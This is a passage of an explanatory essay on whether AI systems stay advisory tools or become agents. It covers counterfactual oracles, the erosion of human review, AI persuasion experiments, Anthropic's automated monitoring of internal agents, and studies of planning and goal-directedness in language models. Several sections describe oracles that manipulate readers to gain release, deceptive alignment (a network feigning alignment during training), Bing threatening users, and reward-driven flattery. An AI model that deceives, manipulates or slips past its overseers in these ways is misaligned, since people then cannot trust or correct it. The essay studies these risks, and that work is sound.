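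The third experiment simulated a news service. At each step a reader arrives, the system chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the reader clicks on something. The system is scored on how accurately it predicts the clicks. Each article at the top increases that type of reader's interest in its topic, and readers who get articles they like are more likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training reached high accuracy sooner than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and the mix of readers faster. Among learners with the same accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60 percent.

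Krueger and colleagues built the influence on readers into the simulation, so their result doesn't measure how strong this effect is in any real news service. It does show that developers can change what a system exploits by changing the training method, even if they leave its score alone. The researchers tried to prevent such exploitation by rotating learners among several copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This mostly worked in the small tests but failed in the news simulation, where the system could only arrange articles and the readers did all the clicking.

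### An answer that earns a reward only if nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove the reward for influencing readers. They make a deliberately pessimistic assumption, that the oracle is extremely intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

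1. Someone asks for a quantity that a machine can later measure, such as a company's profit.
2. On rare, random occasions, the machinery hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle for being close to it.
3. On all other occasions, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

A suitable reward is

−*E* × (*F* − *o*)²

where *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is the true figure, and *E* is 1 if the machinery hides the answer and 0 if people read it. The best answer is therefore the average value of *F* in a world where nobody reads the answer. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the oracle gets no reward when it has readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a causal graph in which the actual state of the world has no effect on the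 oracle's reward. By the test of Kenton and colleagues, the oracle would then have no goal in its readers' world, since different reactions from them would not change its answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. For example, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody read its forecasts, but not when people did.

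For the same company, a forecast of 10.5 would come true if people read it, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for being right when people read its forecasts would learn to give this self-fulfilling answer. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, which would be correct if nobody read the forecast but is wrong once people do. On Braess's map, it might correctly forecast a 40-minute trip by the new link if nobody else would hear of it, but 4,000 drivers who read this forecast would then need 80 minutes. This mismatch is useful for warnings because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes, people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. If an oracle forecasts that a bridge will collapse, its readers can repair the bridge.

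The design restricts what people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that "will this medical treatment work" is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer is hidden. People also must not put the same question to a second oracle after a hidden answer, because the first might then forecast a world in which they read the second one's reply. Plans are a more basic problem because people can't carry out a plan they haven't read, so there is no result to score unless a machine executes it. The counterfactual oracle is therefore much better suited to forecasts than to the advice Karnofsky wanted from a tool.

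Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design can handle some advice, because it restricts the oracle to a list of answers that people already consider safe. To choose a research project, for example, they could fund both the oracle's pick and a random one, then reward the oracle for the difference in results. But safe answers can be unsafe in combination. If two oracles each supply 5 bits of a 10-bit message, they can together send any of 1,024 messages, including one that neither could send alone. Both designs also leave people free to do harm with a true answer.

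### How well people check

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 plans are harmful and reviewers catch 18 of them. If the system proposes plans without regard to the reviewers, they approve the other two. But if developers reward the system for approval, training favours whatever the reviewers approve, including the kinds of harmful plan they tend to miss. Their past catch rate of 90 percent then no longer predicts how many they will catch.

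Gwern argues that people may also check a system less as they come to trust it. Gwern credits Armstrong with the point that a tool's summary may leave out a plan's main drawback or present the plan in the most attractive light. In "advanced chess", where players use engines during the game, people at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. By Gwern's account, from around 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. These examples show how a human check can lose its value, but they do not measure *over-reliance*, which is following automated advice that one should have rejected. To measure it, researchers have to compare how often people follow good advice and bad advice.

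*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) bears on this question indirectly. It reports experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes without being told whether it was a person or an AI, and then rated the proposal again. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After about eight more hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, they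 were still 4.1 points behind.

Much of the AI's advantage came from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also very bad at detecting falsehoods. Their feeling that a persuader had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

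Another experiment measured what people did as well as what they thought. Participants talked either to an AI, which could not move any money itself, or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

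Among participants who answered again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, there was no detectable effect on a new donation. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, and nobody had asked the participants to look for errors. An engineer with a week to review a bridge design would surely do better, but most people who ask a chatbot for advice are in a position more like the participants', and their own sense of whether it is misleading them seems to be a poor safeguard.

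### When human execution limits the system's control

A system controls an outcome to the extent that the outcome depends on its output. A navigation app has no control over the trip if the driver takes the coast road whatever the app suggests, but if the driver always takes its top suggestion, it has as much control over the route as a program that steers. The program is the same in both cases, and the retrained router from the navigation test would adapt whether people or motors carried out its routes. Human execution can therefore reduce a system's control without making it less of an agent, unless execution is part of the definition, as it is for Karnofsky.

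Letting people choose among options limits the system's control when the options really differ and people judge them by something other than the system's ranking. A driver who picks from three routes that all cross the same congested stretch of road has little influence on the result, and whoever decides which routes appear on the screen keeps much of the control.

A human check limits the system when people can test a plan before it does harm, without relying on the system's own account of it. A driver whose route leads to a flooded bridge can do this by seeing the water and stopping. People can also check a mathematical proof this way if a separate program can verify it. In Yudkowsky's example, a person who retypes DNA sequences for a laboratory cannot test the plan independently, because they cannot tell what the sequences would do.

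Even people who only carry out a system's steps usually slow it down, and they may refuse a step that is obviously wrong. This gives little protection when each step looks harmless or when thousands of people act at once. On Braess's map, a driver who refuses the link loses 5 minutes and saves each of the others about 0.6 seconds. But the city's planners could restore the 65-minute trip, because they can see all the traffic and close the link. Seoul did something similar when it removed the Cheonggye Expressway, and traffic around the city sped up.

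## Do better answers require a system that acts?

A plan runs more slowly when a person has to approve or carry out every step. Gwern argues that this delay will lead people to replace tools with agents, whereas Karnofsky expected most software to stay in tool mode. Gwern also argues that agents will answer questions better than tools, because an agent can choose what to read, compute and test. If that is right, even people who only want answers have a reason to build a system that acts.

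### What a human step costs

The argument about delay uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a whole process gains when part of it gets faster. If a person's step takes a fraction *h* of the total time, and developers make everything else *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times as fast. However large *s* gets, this never exceeds 1/*h*. Gwern's example is a high-speed trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay. Even a perfect program could then trade no more than twice as fast.

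Suppose a job takes an hour, half of it a person's work and half a machine's. As the machine improves, the company gains more and more by removing the person:

| Speed of the machine | Time with the person | Time without the person | Speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at first | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 times |
| 10 times as fast | 33 minutes | 3 minutes | 11 times |
| 100 times as fast | 30.3 minutes | 0.3 minutes | 101 times |

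Gwern concludes that a company may eventually replace the person with a machine that is worse in many ways, simply because the machine is faster or cheaper.

The law applies to a single job whose steps happen in sequence. It limits the volume of work less strictly, since one person can supervise several machines if they don't all need attention at once. The table also assumes that the person contributes nothing a machine could not. Suppose instead that a machine takes 10 minutes alone and succeeds 40 percent of the time, while a machine and a person together take 40 minutes and succeed 80 percent of the time. If an automatic test catches every failure, the machine alone produces a success every 25 minutes on average and the pair one every 50, so the person is a bottleneck. But if someone has to spend 20 minutes checking each result from the machine alone, its successes take 75 minutes each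 on average, so the person may be well worth the delay when failures are hard to detect.

Gwern adds that people usually want results rather than advice. A driver would rather be driven to the destination than receive excellent directions. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters could slow the shift to agents, but expects people to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse.

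### Choosing what to learn from

A toy problem illustrates the claim about intelligence. Suppose a landslide has blocked a 1,024-mile road, and a test at any point shows whether the landslide is ahead or behind. If you always test the middle of the remaining stretch, ten tests narrow the location down to a mile. If you test at random points, you need on the order of a thousand. Gwern cites a similar result from research on *active learning*, in which a system picks the examples it learns from. On one simple problem, this reduces the number of examples needed to reach an error of *ε* from about 1/*ε* to about log(1/*ε*).

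AlphaGo is a larger example. Its developers first trained it to predict moves in human games, which by Gwern's account brought it to the level of a professional. It became superhuman only by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never came up in those games.

Systems that only imitate people also do badly on long tasks. Suppose such a system has a 0.1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step, and that after one mistake it gets every later step wrong because nothing in its examples resembles its new situation. On average, it will get about 0.05 steps wrong in a ten-step task and about 5 in a hundred-step task, so a task ten times as long has roughly a hundred times as many errors. A system that learns from its own attempts makes mistakes during training and can learn to recover from them.

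These are good reasons to let a system make choices, but Gwern counts many things as actions, including attention (how a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others), deciding how long to compute, picking training examples, searching the internet and running experiments. Karnofsky could accept the first three in a tool. Training by trial and error can also produce a system that only gives advice. AlphaGo's practice games took place in a simulation and affected nobody, and a player can use the finished program to study positions. If attention is enough to make a system an agent, nearly every modern language model was an agent before anyone connected it to outside systems.

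That leaves searches, code and experiments, and even these do not strictly require the system to execute anything. It can ask a person to look up a page and then read the result, but this is slower. Suppose a research question takes 200 look-ups of two seconds each, and each one depends on the last. The system can finish them on its own in under seven minutes. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, they take an hour and 47 minutes. People will not sit through hundreds of approvals for a slightly better answer, so in practice much of the gain in intelligence from acting depends on speed.

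### The proof that an agent can always match a tool

Gwern gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose to do nothing except communicate. Where other actions don't help, it can leave them out and match the tool. Where they do help, it can take them and do better. If *T* is the set of strategies open to a tool and *A* is the larger set open to an agent, then

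best value in *A* ≥ best value in *T*

because adding options to a list never makes the best one worse.

This is correct, but a trained system does not always find the best option on its list. Gwern notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and is in use for long enough that the gains from learning this outweigh the losses made while learning it.

Both can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose a system answers 80 percent of questions correctly from memory. On half the questions, searching the web would raise this to 95 percent, and on the other half it would turn up misleading pages and lower it to 60. If the system judges correctly whether to search a fraction *q* of the time, its accuracy is

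70 + 17.5*q* percent

A system that decides when to search gets 87.5 percent of answers right if its judgement is perfect. If it decides by tossing a coin, it gets 78.75 percent, which is worse than never searching. It has to be right about when to search at least 57 percent of the time to match the tool. If it reaches perfect judgement but gives 300 extra wrong answers while learning, it then gains 7.5 correct answers per hundred questions, so it needs another 4,000 questions to make up the loss.

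Gwern also acknowledges that agents are harder to build, can need more data and may take much more computing power to train. A developer with a fixed budget has to compare the tool and the agent that the budget will buy, and the proof does not cover that comparison. The proof also takes the measure of value as given. If value means the accuracy of the answers, an agent can score higher than every tool while doing damage in the process of finding them. Extra options do no harm when a system chooses perfectly and has the right objective, but developers have no guarantee that their system does both.

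### From reading web pages to running code

WebGPT, which OpenAI developed in 2021, acted only in a mild sense, since searching the web and reading pages changes almost nothing in the world. The reasoning models that followed in 2024 improved their answers by writing out long chains of reasoning first. Gwern counts deciding how long to compute as an action, but it requires no contact with the outside world. Some of the progress in question answering since WebGPT therefore came without any new ability to act on the outside world.

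Other questions are hard to answer without acting. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that develops the language model Claude, describes a test called CORE-Bench. A model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun everything and confirm that the results match. AI systems succeeded roughly 20 percent of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later. A system that only reads the code can guess whether it will reproduce the results, but someone has to run the code to confirm that it does.

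Companies moved quickly from building systems that answer questions to building systems that act. The index by Casper and colleagues lists 67 agentic systems available by the end of 2024, about half of them released in the second half of that year. Fifty of the 67 specialised in software engineering or operating a computer. More recently, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls that agents made to outside tools through Anthropic's API (the interface through which other programs use its models), and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

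The difficulty of checking work probably explains part of this. A programmer can run automatic tests on new code and undo a change that fails them. Nobody has a comparable test for a legal strategy or a conversation with an angry customer, so human review is more valuable there. Software developers were also the first to have the tools.

Another Anthropic study, covering a million chats and a million API records from November 2025, gives some idea of what the person adds. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports the results. Through the API, where programs often run the model without a person present, Claude's success rate fell to 50 percent on tasks that would take a human about 3.5 hours. In chats, where users can correct Claude as it works, the rate fell to 50 percent at about 19 hours. The comparison isn't controlled, because people choose which tasks to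 bring to a chat, they may split a long task into easier pieces, and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. But the difference is large, and it suggests that people help more than they hinder. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Anthropic's Peter McCrory observes that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks, which makes human direction more valuable there.

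Some leading systems hardly act. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence, and two of its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Its training data were mainly shapes that laboratories had already measured. It runs no experiments, and biologists decide what to do with its predictions. Prediction alone works well here because the question has a definite answer and decades of data already existed. A tool that only predicts is less likely to succeed where the useful data do not exist until someone tries something.

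### Maps, driverless taxis and recommended videos

Google Maps is still a tool by Karnofsky's criterion. Google has added its language model Gemini, so drivers can ask aloud for a restaurant along the way, but they still steer. Waymo, Google's sister company, has carried paying passengers in driverless cars since 2020 and now operates in several American cities. Both versions of Karnofsky's instruction set now exist for the same job. Gwern was right that people would want to arrive without driving, but the replacement has been slow, and people still drive nearly all cars. A mistake on the road can kill someone, and nobody can undo it the way a programmer undoes a bad change.

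Gwern doubts that Maps was ever purely a tool. Google presumably experiments on its users constantly, showing different people different versions of the product and keeping whichever increases use. It also receives data on where they then drive. Gwern therefore suggests that Maps may be a "secret agent" whose hidden reward is web traffic. This is plausible for Google and Maps together, since they form a closed loop in which Google uses the results to change the product. But it doesn't follow that the program compares routes by how much advertising they would bring in. The loop could instead affect which businesses appear on the map or how the app words its suggestions.

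YouTube's recommendations are a clearer case. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning, which accounts for how recommendations affect the user's later behavior. Gwern quotes a 2019 talk in which the work's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said that "we can really lead the users toward a different state". Both versions are tools by Karnofsky's criterion, because the viewer does all the clicking. Commercial pressure made the system more goal-directed, even though it still only recommends videos.

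### How much work has moved to the machine

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. These are the upper levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task | Direct it closely |
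| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a general instruction | Supervise |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Identifies a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

Claude led 26 percent of the research work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5.

The scale comes from *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, in which the research group Epoch AI divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic began with about 15,000 tasks drawn from work records and messages from July. Staff sorted these into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how people at the company did each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude assigned the levels.

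Anthropic measured its own work with its own product, which it has some reason to make look capable. A model may well misjudge how much of a task another copy of it did. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI. The rise since February is probably more informative than the 26 percent figure, as long as the graders made similar errors in both months. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that depend less on judgements of individual tasks. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital such as computers, which should rise if machines replace researchers.

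Anthropic's staff also delegate much of the checking. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Software checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another program flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of the most serious. Replacing human approval with software removes the delay that Amdahl's law describes, but people then see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged records.

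Outside the company, users of the coding agent Claude Code have loosened their control in a similar way. According to The Decoder, new users let it work without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Yet the experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong. Half of all turns last under about 45 seconds, so the long autonomous runs that attract attention are rare.

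### Waiting for people

Anthropic (2026) says it has run into Amdahl's law itself. Claude now writes most of the company's code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint. A study of the company's workforce, published in October 2026, found that by August, the agents employees directed were working about six hours for every hour their users worked. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that these agents spent around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input.

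If 80 percent of session time is spent waiting for a person, an infinitely fast model would make a session only 1.25 times as fast, while a person who always answered at once could make it five times as fast. However, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, gives the figure as 80 percent of session *delays*, which does not support this calculation. Even if the first version is right, people may spend some of the waiting time at lunch or busy with another agent rather than thinking about the agent's question. Supervision is still taking up more of their effort, as the share of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent the following spring.

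All these figures come from Anthropic, but METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to some of its internal records and staff from August to October 2026. According to the summary of METR's report in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributes around 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this figure is also very uncertain. Staff told METR that the research advanced mainly with help from AI, and much less through fully autonomous contributions.

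This suggests that a company can get a large speed-up while people still direct most of the work, which is evidence against the strongest version of Gwern's economic argument. However, the same staff expected autonomous contributions to matter more soon. The public also cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

In informal polls, some employees said that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. It had similarly criticized an earlier staff survey for its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions (METR, 2026). But even if the answer of 12 were accurate, the company could be only twice as fast, by Amdahl's law, if 45 percent of the process did not speed up.

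### Judging the predictions of 2012

*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, April 2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether Karnofsky or his critics had been right. JP Addison replied that both sides had been fairly wrong. He wrote that AI had become more general than the tool camp would have predicted but was also "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he had expected so much general ability to require agency. His criticism about generality fits Drexler, who expected a collection of specialised services, better than Karnofsky, who had described a single general tool. On rereading, Addison noticed that Karnofsky had argued mainly against the idea that AGI *must* be an agent, and he thought the AI of 2023 supported Karnofsky's argument.

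Others expected AI systems to become more like agents. A reader of *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* on the forum LessWrong gave Karnofsky credit for partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because people were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. Kokotajlo said he would count himself very wrong if, five years later, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions on their own or to learn while in use, unless a coordinated slowdown had played a part.

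The deadline is April 2028, but agents that work for hours on software already rule out that outcome. The evidence on whether generality requires agency favours Karnofsky more. The models of 2023 could answer questions on almost any subject before developers had trained them to carry out long tasks. He was much worse at predicting what people would do with such a model. He thought connecting Google Maps to a car was neither easy nor tempting, but users began connecting language models to other software within months of getting access to them.

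## Do capable question-answering systems acquire goals?

People who connect a language model to other software choose to let it act. A separate worry is that a system trained only to answer questions could come to pursue goals that nobody chose. One of Carlsmith's two oracles, which picks its business advice for its effect on the directors, would be such a system. Training might produce a system like this if the network learns to search for ways to reach some objective. A network that predicts human writing might also imitate people who have goals, perhaps so well that it no longer matters whether the goals are its own.

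### Training a network that searches

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer shaped it to do this, but the cap doesn't search for anything. They call a system an *optimiser* only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it, as A* does. Training is also a search, through a network's possible settings, and *learned optimisation* occurs when training produces a network that runs its own search.

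Developers don't write the objective of that inner search. Training keeps whatever objective led to high scores, which may not be the one they intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training is red. A network that looks for doors and a network that looks for red things would score equally well. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the network that looks for red things would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

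A simple model suggests when training would favour a learned search. Suppose that training can do *P* bits of selection in total, and that there are *N* kinds of problem, each needing a completely different strategy. Spreading the selection evenly gives each kind *P*/*N* bits. Alternatively, training can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a search that does *x* bits of selection on whatever problem comes up. Each problem then gets

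(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x* bits

Let *P* be 1,000, and let a search that does 10 bits cost 500 to build.

| Kinds of problem | Bits per problem without a learned search | Bits per problem with one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.5 |

With these numbers, the search is worth building if there are more than 50 kinds of problem. A system that answers questions on any subject may not be as far above that threshold as it seems, because real questions have a lot in common. A network that has learned grammar and arithmetic can use them almost everywhere without searching.

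Hubinger and colleagues give other reasons why training might or might not produce a network that searches. Training tends to favour compact solutions, and rules for solving any maze take up less space than a list of turns for one very long maze. A network can also run a longer search if it can store intermediate results, which language models now do by writing out their reasoning. On the other hand, a search takes longer to run than a stored rule of thumb. Training also improves a network in small steps, so it may never arrive at a search algorithm if half of one is useless. To make learned search less likely, they suggest training many systems on narrow tasks, as Drexler had proposed, but developers have mostly trained single systems on a wide range of tasks.

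A learned search could be as harmless as a chess engine's. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a network has a different objective from the one its developers intended, but models its training well enough to behave as they want because doing so helps it reach its own objective later. Its test results would look like those of a network that shared the developers' aims. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that no existing system was a dangerous optimiser of this kind, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimiser at all.

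### Imitating people who have goals

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how developers can turn a language model that has only learned to predict text into a chatbot. They put a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue before the user's message, and the model continues the text as such an assistant probably would. Shanahan and colleagues call this role-play. Following the writer Janus, they distinguish the *simulator*, which is the model and the software that draws tokens from it, from the *simulacra*, the characters that appear in its text. A character can seem to have beliefs and goals, but in their view the simulator has no agency of its own, "not even in a degraded sense".

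Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot never settles on one character, but produces text consistent with many, and the conversation gradually rules some of them out. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, and finally asks what the object was. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. They note that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue. Recent models often write such reasoning before they answer, so the comparison fits them less well.

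This account explains some alarming behaviour without assuming that the system has hidden goals. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and told some that it loved them. Novels and films are full of rejected lovers and AIs that attack people to protect themselves, so a model trained on human writing can imitate either.

But playing a part can have real effects. If a character in a story sends a threatening email and the model has access to a mail account, someone receives it. Shanahan and colleagues accept that the difference between playing an agent and being one then starts to look "a little moot".

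Predicting people may also lead to learned optimisation. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that to predict what a person will do, a network may need something like human judgement, including motives for choosing one thing over another. Once it had learned to reason about how people pursue goals, it could use the same machinery to pursue a goal itself. Yudkowsky has argued that predicting text can require more ability than its writers had. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes.

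Greater ability does not by itself give a predictor a goal. An excellent predictor of chess games would predict a beginner's blunders as readily as a master's best moves. An excellent predictor of text would likewise continue a story in which the hero's plan fails. The goals in its text change with the characters. If a network had instead learned to search for outputs that meet some objective, that objective would stay in the network whatever the user typed.

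### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning makes both accounts more worrying. A common method rewards a language model for good answers but subtracts a penalty for moving away from what it would originally have written. If *r* is the reward for an answer and *β* (beta) is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

new probability ∝ old probability × e<sup>*r*/*β*</sup>

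Suppose the original model gives a plain answer 90 percent of the time and a flattering one 10 percent of the time, and that raters give the flattering answer one point more. With a *β* of 1, the trained model would flatter 23 percent of the time, so it would still mostly imitate the original. With a *β* of 0.1, it would flatter more than 99.9 percent of the time, and the original model's habits would hardly matter. Real training usually stops well before the optimum the formula describes, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

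If the reward depends on the result of a long task, training favours whatever helps a network finish such tasks, which may include searching for plans. Hubinger and colleagues therefore concentrate on reinforcement learning, although they think learned optimisation could arise in other ways.

Reinforcement learning makes a model that imitates people produce one character much more reliably, and it rewards that character for succeeding. The model's apparent goals then depend less on the user's words, and there is less reason to distinguish the character from the network. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models that had not yet been trained this way.

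It is unclear which goal such training would instil. A model that tries to be honest and a model that tries to get high ratings would give the same answers wherever raters can recognise the truth. Their answers would differ on questions where raters score a falsehood higher than the truth, just as the two networks in the maze differ once the doors are blue.

### Finding a plan inside a language model

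In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku by having it complete a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Although the model writes one token at a time, the researchers found signs of both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. This suggests that it didn't wait until the last word to look for a rhyme.

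They found these by breaking the network's activity into *features*, patterns that each tend to accompany a recognisable idea, such as a word or a sound. They then changed features to see whether the poem changed. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the line ended in "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme, and in "habit" when they suppressed only "rabbit". They also inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. The model often rebuilt the whole line to lead up to the new ending. In the "rabbit" couplet, changing the features had an effect only when they did it at the line break.

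The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some. Studies of other models have found less planning. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of open models, whose networks anyone can inspect. They trained a simple program called a *probe* to guess the coming rhyme word from a network's activity at the line break. The probe worked well on the largest model in each family. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. If a model relied on the original activity to choose its rhyme, the second line should have switched to the new rhyme.

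Gemma-3-27B switched 63 percent of the time when researchers made the change at the most effective layer. This figure comes from only five pairs of couplets, with rates from 40 to 90 percent. The other models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, almost never switched and kept relying on the last word of the first line. The probe had found information about the rhyme at the line break in these models too, but they did not use it there. Finding information that a plan would need inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network plans. The same is true of the world models in the theorem of Richens and colleagues.

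*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that even larger models seldom planned far ahead when writing couplets. They began the second line with little planning and turned to the rhyme near its end. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, requiring that something in the network cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a", and removing the feature for "accountant" changes that choice.

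Where the planning happens also varies between models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that Gemma2 9B has a feature for words that rhyme with "night", and that this feature is active at both the line break and the rhyme word. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active at the rhyme word but not at the line break.

Anthropic's experiment shows that a network can settle on an ending and write towards it, although nobody programmed it to plan. But the plan covered one line of verse, and the need for a rhyme came from the prompt. The experiment also does not show learned optimisation in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The network had two candidate endings active at once, which looks like a comparison, but the intervention did not reveal an explicit objective for scoring them. The network is also much weaker than the best systems of late 2026, which can do most of their planning in written reasoning.

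### Measuring how hard models try

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities towards a goal in the prompt. The measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives a low score to a system that tries hard but lacks skill. Everitt and colleagues wanted to separate effort from skill, so they defined goal-directedness as

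(actual score − score of random choices) / (score with full use of its abilities − score of random choices)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model's towers average 16. If it measures blocks well enough to average 17, its goal-directedness score is 0.5. If 16 is the best average its measuring skill allows, the score is 1.

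To estimate what each model could do, they tested it separately on the parts of a task, such as measuring one block. They then gave it four larger tasks with three to five simulated blocks:

- **Information gathering:** measure the blocks with an imprecise instrument and build the tallest two-block tower.
- **Cognitive effort:** read the heights of all the blocks and divide them into two towers as equal as possible.
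- **Plan and execute:** build the two equal towers, even though a fifth of actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt.
- **Combined task:** do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Averaging four measurements of a block halves the typical error, and the models could take unlimited measurements. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers using those single measurements.

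Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but it did no better than other models when it also had to choose the towers, so it scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the measure captures something general about the models. Adding "really go for it" to the instructions helped a little, and telling a model that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

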